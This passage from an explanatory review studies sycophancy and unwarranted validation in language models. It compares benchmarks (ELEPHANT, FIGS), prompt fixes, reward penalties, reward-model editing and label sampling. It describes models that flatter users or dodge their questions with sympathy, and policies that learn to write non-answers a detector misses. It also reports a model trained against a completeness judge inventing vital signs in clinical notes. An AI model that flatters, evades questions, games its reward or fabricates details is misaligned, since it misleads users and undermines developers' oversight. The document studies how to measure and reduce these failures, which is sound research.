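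A judge model then grades each axis from 1 (a pass) to 4. For sycophancy, it identifies the sentence that most strongly gives the user the praise, blame or credit he wanted, and checks whether the recommendation would hold without it. If so, the failure is mild. For calibrated validation, it checks whether the reply would still address the person who wrote if its warm words were removed. Stock sympathy followed by a generic checklist can therefore fail.

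On held-out conversations, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for validation, on a scale where 1 is perfect and near misses earn partial credit. People's agreement with one another was about 0.6 when the researchers pooled their labels. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, although people don't agree especially well.

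The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 50 of *ELEPHANT*'s prompts in six styles. In the first five styles in the table, the model reaches the conclusion the facts support, while in the last it agrees with the user regardless.

| Share of replies flagged | ELEPHANT validation | ELEPHANT indirectness | ELEPHANT framing | FIGS sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 94% | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Cold | 8% | 0% | 76% | 10% |
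| Direct advice | 18% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Gentle suggestions | 52% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Advice built on the user's own goal | 42% | 8% | 96% | 10% |
| Flattering endorsement | 100% | 16% | 96% | 82% |

*ELEPHANT*'s validation score separates warm replies from cold ones, and its indirectness score identifies gentle suggestions, but neither separates good advice from flattery. The framing score is high for every style, because even a good adviser usually accepts much of what the user has said.

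Optimising for low *ELEPHANT* scores would likely produce curt advice. *FIGS* tested such advice by having the same model write 200 replies with no sympathy or hedging and as many challenges to the user's premises as possible. *ELEPHANT* flagged only 2.5% of them for validation, none for indirectness and 19% for framing. Only 6.5% failed on *FIGS*'s sycophancy axis, but 56.5% failed on calibrated validation. One reply, to a user worried that new coworkers would dismiss her because of her looks, began by telling her to stop treating her appearance as the main explanation.

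This result follows partly from the scoring rules, since a scheme that requires acknowledgement will fail replies written to leave it out. It still shows that a model can get nearly the best possible *ELEPHANT* scores by dropping the sympathy that people may have good reason to want. No users rated the cold replies, so the 56.5% doesn't measure harm.

### The three replies under each scheme

None of these experiments includes a reply that sympathises and leaves the question open. The table applies the published rules to the three replies to the man who shouted at his colleague. Nobody has run the scorers on those replies, so the entries are inferences. The last row uses the labels from *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, where a judge decides whether a reply endorses the poster, challenges him or does neither.

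| | Validating answer | Validating non-answer | Endorsing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT validation | Flagged | Flagged | Unclear |
| ELEPHANT indirectness | Not flagged | Probably flagged | Not flagged |
| ELEPHANT framing | Unclear | Probably flagged | Probably flagged |
| FIGS sycophancy | Pass | Probably a mild failure | Failure |
| FIGS calibrated validation | Pass | Possible failure | Failure |
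| Stance label | Challenge | Neither | Endorse |

*ELEPHANT* comes closest to detecting the non-answer, by combining labels for validation and indirectness. But "Be kind to yourself tonight" is a direct instruction, so a scorer might count the reply as clear guidance even though it's about something the man didn't ask. A considerate answer that says "you might want to apologise" would be labelled both validating and indirect.

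*FIGS* would probably fail the non-answer for incidental reasons. The line about how much he cares about his work is praise with little support, which breaks a rule on proportionate assessments. The reply also says he is under pressure, which he never mentioned, and *FIGS* counts invented circumstances as a validation failure. Without those two sentences, the only rule that would clearly apply is that the user should be able to find the conclusion the model's analysis supports. A reply with no analysis arguably has no conclusion to hide. The research behind that rule is more relevant, because it found that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad social consequences.

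The endorsing reply fails on both *FIGS* axes. It tells him he was right, and it is too cold to acknowledge that he feels awful.

### Tests split by fault

Only the stance label puts the three replies in different categories. It works best in the test that *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* built around it, which scores at-fault and blameless posters separately and can include a request for honesty.

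The honesty request can also help detect validating non-answers. When a user has asked the model to tell him directly if he was wrong, it is much harder to defend sympathy without advice by arguing that he mainly wanted comfort. If the man who shouted adds such a request and still gets only sympathy, the reply has not given him what he asked for.

The published analysis counts "neither" as a form of not endorsing, so it would show no change if a model moved from telling people they were wrong to sympathising without a verdict. Developers could report the "neither" rate separately for at-fault posters who asked for honesty, along with the share of those replies that were warm. This would be the closest count of validating non-answers possible with existing labels. It would still include some useful replies, such as one that asks what happened next, and it works only for conflicts in which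 someone has already judged who was at fault.

### Instructions to the finished model

The easiest correction is to instruct a trained model to behave differently, which leaves the reward unchanged. *FIGS* measured the drawbacks of doing this in eight models. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios. These rates overstate ordinary behaviour, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed. Seven of the eight failed on calibrated validation in at most 5.5% of cases. The eighth, Grok 4.6, failed in 26.4% and had the lowest sycophancy rate.

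A prompt that put factual accuracy first cut sycophancy failures by 24 to 57 percentage points. But validation failures rose in all eight models, and the increase was statistically significant in five. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase. In Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and the validation failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

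The researchers then wrote a prompt that kept the rules about standing firm but also asked for proportionate warmth and attention to what users disclose. They tested it on four models:

| Failure rate, sycophancy / calibrated validation | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% / 5.5% | 7.4% / 41.8% | 24.9% / under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 15.5% | 8.2% / under 2% |

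The other two models, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed the same pattern. The balanced prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points less but avoided nearly all the loss of warmth. The researchers had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so the results show that a prompt can do well on both axes of this benchmark, but not that it would work elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues tried other ways to reduce social sycophancy, including rewriting the user's message in the third person and training with DPO. They report mixed results and note that deciding where to apply such fixes is hard because users sometimes want affirmation.

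### Penalising the trait in the reward

A prompt doesn't change which replies the reward model scores highly, so the next round of training can restore the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward itself by subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false claim. They work out how large $\lambda$ has to be to stop training from increasing such agreement. The derivation works for any trait that a reply either has or lacks, so the penalty can also apply to replies that validate the user without answering the question.

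Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's replies that have the trait. The average of the training multiplier $e^{\beta r}$ for replies with the trait, and for those without it, is

$$m_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{trait}\big], \qquad m_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{no trait}\big].$$

If $p'$ is the share after training, the odds have changed by the ratio of the two:

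$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every reply with the trait multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$ and leaves $m_0$ alone. The share stays at or below its starting level if $e^{-\beta\lambda}\,m_1/m_0 \leq 1$. Taking logarithms gives the smallest penalty that achieves this:

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

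In the earlier example, 30% of base replies were validating non-answers, and each scored one unit above every other reply. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{\beta}$, so $\lambda^* = 1$ at any strength of training. At $\beta = 2$, this penalty keeps the share at 30% instead of letting it rise to 76%. Half the penalty would let the share rise to 54%, and one and a half times the penalty would cut it to 14%.

The penalty takes the same amount of reward from every reply with the trait, so it doesn't change how the policy ranks non-answers against each other, or answers against each other. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that meet the constraint, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

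When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how strongly the developer trains. In the earlier example, where agreeing replies all score 1 but one correcting reply in ten scores 5, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.21 at $\beta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gives zero, because the rare excellent replies already suppress the trait. A developer who measured the penalty in a light training run and reused it in a heavier one could therefore penalise replies unnecessarily.

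The constraint also takes the base policy as its standard, which is a poor choice for the small open models in which validation rose mostly during SFT. OLMo 3 validated 74% of at-fault posters before any preference tuning. A penalty set by this formula would prevent preference tuning from raising that rate, but would allow the rate to stay where it was.

### What the penalty needs from a detector

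Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, and they describe this part of their work as theoretical. Using it in practice would require reliable detectors for both agreement and false claims, because the penalty applies only when the user's claim is false. For validation, a developer would need to detect whether the user asked a question and whether the reply leaves it open.

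Small gaps in a detector can matter a great deal. Suppose the detector in the example above misses one in five validating non-answers, and the developer uses the penalty of 1. The missed replies keep their full reward. Their share of all the policy's replies grows from 6% to 32% at $\beta = 2$ and 90% at $\beta = 5$, as the policy learns to write the sort of non-answer that the detector misses. *FIGS* warns against using its own judge as a reward or a data filter because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of ten rules.

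A penalty reduces warmth through its detector's false alarms. The next table uses the earlier base policy, whose responses are 30% validating non-answers, 30% validating answers and 40% blunt answers, with a reward model that gives one point for acknowledging feelings and nothing for answering. Training uses $\beta = 2$, and each penalty is set to the $\lambda^*$ for what its detector detects.

| | Validating non-answers | Validating answers | Blunt answers |
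|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Penalty of 1 on all sympathy | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Penalty of 0.34 on non-answers only | 30% | 59% | 11% |

Both penalties bring non-answers back to 30%. Penalising all sympathy, which is roughly what using *ELEPHANT*'s validation scorer would do, also cuts considerate answers from 46% to 30% and makes blunt replies five times as common. The more precise detector allows a smaller penalty and leaves more replies that are both warm and useful. It would still penalise comforting someone who only wanted to talk, unless the developer switched it off for messages without a question.

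Papadatos and Freedman (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N. The signal can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The result is encouraging, but best-of-N only chooses among replies the model already writes. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the signal because it can move the model towards replies that were rare at first.

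*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* applied that harder test to its penalties, and their effects varied from run to run. The researchers first penalised endorsement of users who wanted to reflect on or argue through their situation. Endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. In a third, it fell in conversations like the training ones but rose by 9.5 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The researchers also tried a penalty that depended on whether the user was at fault. The first version collapsed. The second eliminated endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in the third.

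The second version preserved warranted validation better than a penalty that ignored fault, by about 7 points. The difference is small and the method is unreliable, but the result supports the idea that a more selective penalty reduces warmth less. The researchers don't recommend any of their penalties as a fix, and they didn't try the exact one that Shapira and colleagues derived.

### Retraining or editing the reward model

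A developer can also try to change the reward model's preference itself, rather than offset it with an explicit penalty. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added pairs like those in its tests to the training data, always labelling the version with the exaggerated feature as the worse one. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held steady.

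These are averages over all five features. On sycophancy, the original reward models were already close to people's preferences, so training pairs that always mark agreeableness as worse could make a reward model penalize it more than its raters would.

How much warmth the model loses depends largely on the choice of preference pairs. If a developer took a reply with both sympathy and advice, removed the sympathy, and labelled the warmer version as worse, the reward model would learn to penalize sympathy. Removing the advice instead, and labelling the version without it as worse, would teach the model to reward advice, since both replies would open with the same kind words. Other pairs could preserve sympathy where it is appropriate, for example by ranking a sympathetic reply above unwanted advice when someone writes only that his day went badly. None of these studies trained on such a set.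 The closest existing material is the matched warm replies in *FIGS*, which differ only in their conclusions.

*FIGS* concludes that nobody has yet established a way to fix sycophancy during training, because models can become sycophantic even when trained on carefully filtered data, as the experiments on OLMo 3 illustrate.

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model without retraining it. They collect pairs of replies that differ in one feature, such as whether the answer begins with "I'm not entirely sure", and record the reward model's activations for each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\mathbf p$ associated with the feature. They then remove that direction from the activations $\mathbf h$ of any new reply before the reward model computes its score:

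$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}} = \mathbf h - (\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

The edit worked better for length and hedging than for agreement and style, and it didn't noticeably reduce the reward models' accuracy on a general benchmark. Fein and colleagues suggest that features such as agreement are entangled with real signs of quality, so removing one direction tends to redirect the bias.

The formula suggests why validation would be difficult to correct this way too. If the score is a linear function of the activations, $r = \mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h$, the edit lowers it by $(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf p)(\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)$. The first factor is the same for every message, so each unit of sympathy loses the same reward wherever it appears. The edit can stop a reward model from rewarding sympathetic language, but it can't easily keep the reward for comforting someone who is grieving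 while removing it for sympathy that dodges a question, so much warranted warmth could be lost.

Correcting for uncertainty may be more useful here than correcting for sympathy. After the uncertainty correction, the reward models still scored direct answers higher when they had ranked the options correctly, but scored hedged answers higher when they had not. Removing the penalty on hedging could help honest advice compete with a sympathetic non-answer, and it would not lower the scores of warm replies.

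### Choosing which replies experts check

All these corrections assume that the developer knows what the reward model gets wrong. If replies that validate the user without answering the question are rare before training, a sample of ordinary replies may contain none. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which replies a developer should send to experts when it can afford only a few labels. They assume that a cheap judge scores replies during training, and that the developer uses the experts' labels to correct the judge before training begins.

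Their method, envelope sampling, looks for replies that training might make common. For each reply $x$, it considers every plausible correction $f$ to the judge and takes the highest probability that a policy trained on any of them would give the reply:

$$\rho^*(x) \propto \sup_{f}\, \pi_f(x)$$

The developer can first train a policy against the uncorrected judge. Replies sampled from that policy show what the judge overrates, and keeping a larger share of the less likely ones covers a wider range of mistakes. The theory assumes that the judge is roughly right to begin with, which usually nobody can verify.

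In one experiment on sycophancy, a user states a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the model can give either that answer or the correct one. The researchers prompted a judge model to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already right. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

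This experiment was deliberately simple. It used 58 questions with two possible answers each, and the correction changed only the scores of labeled answers. The researchers calculated the trained policy from the formula without training a model. The judge rewarded agreement with a false answer, so the experiment included no sympathetic replies.

In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a small model to write clinical notes for a judge that rewarded completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. A stronger model labelled eight notes, and another rewrote the judge's instructions using those labels. When the eight notes were ordinary, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When they came from envelope sampling, the figure was 1.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 1.6%.

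How much the method helps with validation depends on how common the non-answers are. If they make up 30% of replies, an ordinary sample of 256 will contain about 77, and a developer hardly needs a special method to find them. If they make up one in a thousand, the same sample has a 77% chance of containing none. How much warmth is lost depends on the experts, because the corrected judge can learn to keep warranted comfort only if they approve of it and mark down sympathy that evades a question.

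### Changing the raters, the instructions and the users

When raters do prefer validation to an answer, developers' remaining option is to change how they collect feedback. If the author-coupling conjecture of Shapira and colleagues is right, independent raters should produce less sycophantic reward models than raters who wrote the prompts. Independent raters would still reward a misconception that most people share, however.

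Using independent raters could make a model's replies less warm, because a stranger has to guess what the prompt's author wanted and may reject comfort that the author would have been right to value. One compromise is for the author to write down what he wants before seeing any replies, then let someone else choose between them. These studies did not directly test either the possible loss of warmth or this compromise.

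Changing the rating instructions might also help, though none of these studies compares different instructions. The two axes in *FIGS* suggest asking raters separately whether the reply answers the user's question and whether it responds well to the user's feelings. A single overall choice doesn't record why the rater made it, so the reward model is trained without that information. With separate ratings, a developer could reward warmth only in replies that answer the question. Raters would also need a way to mark that the user hadn't asked anything, so that replies to people who only wanted company aren't penalized for not answering a question.

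Clearer instructions should help most with non-answers that validate the user, because a rater can check whether a reply says anything about apologising. They may help less with endorsement, which lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues often missed.

For models that learn from users' reactions, the equivalent step is to check who the users are and limit the share who seek validation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* provides experimental evidence that makes this the best supported of the changes to inputs, at least for one small model and simulated users.

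Changing the mix of users also has a drawback. With the usual share of validation-seekers, the trained models told 67% to 78% of blameless posters that they had done nothing wrong, compared with 61% before training. Many of those posters would lose this deserved reassurance if the developer removed the validation-seekers. Adding users who reward a challenge might lower the rate further. A developer who changes the mix should therefore measure responses to both blameless posters and those at fault, because a model could endorse fewer people at fault simply by becoming harder on everyone.
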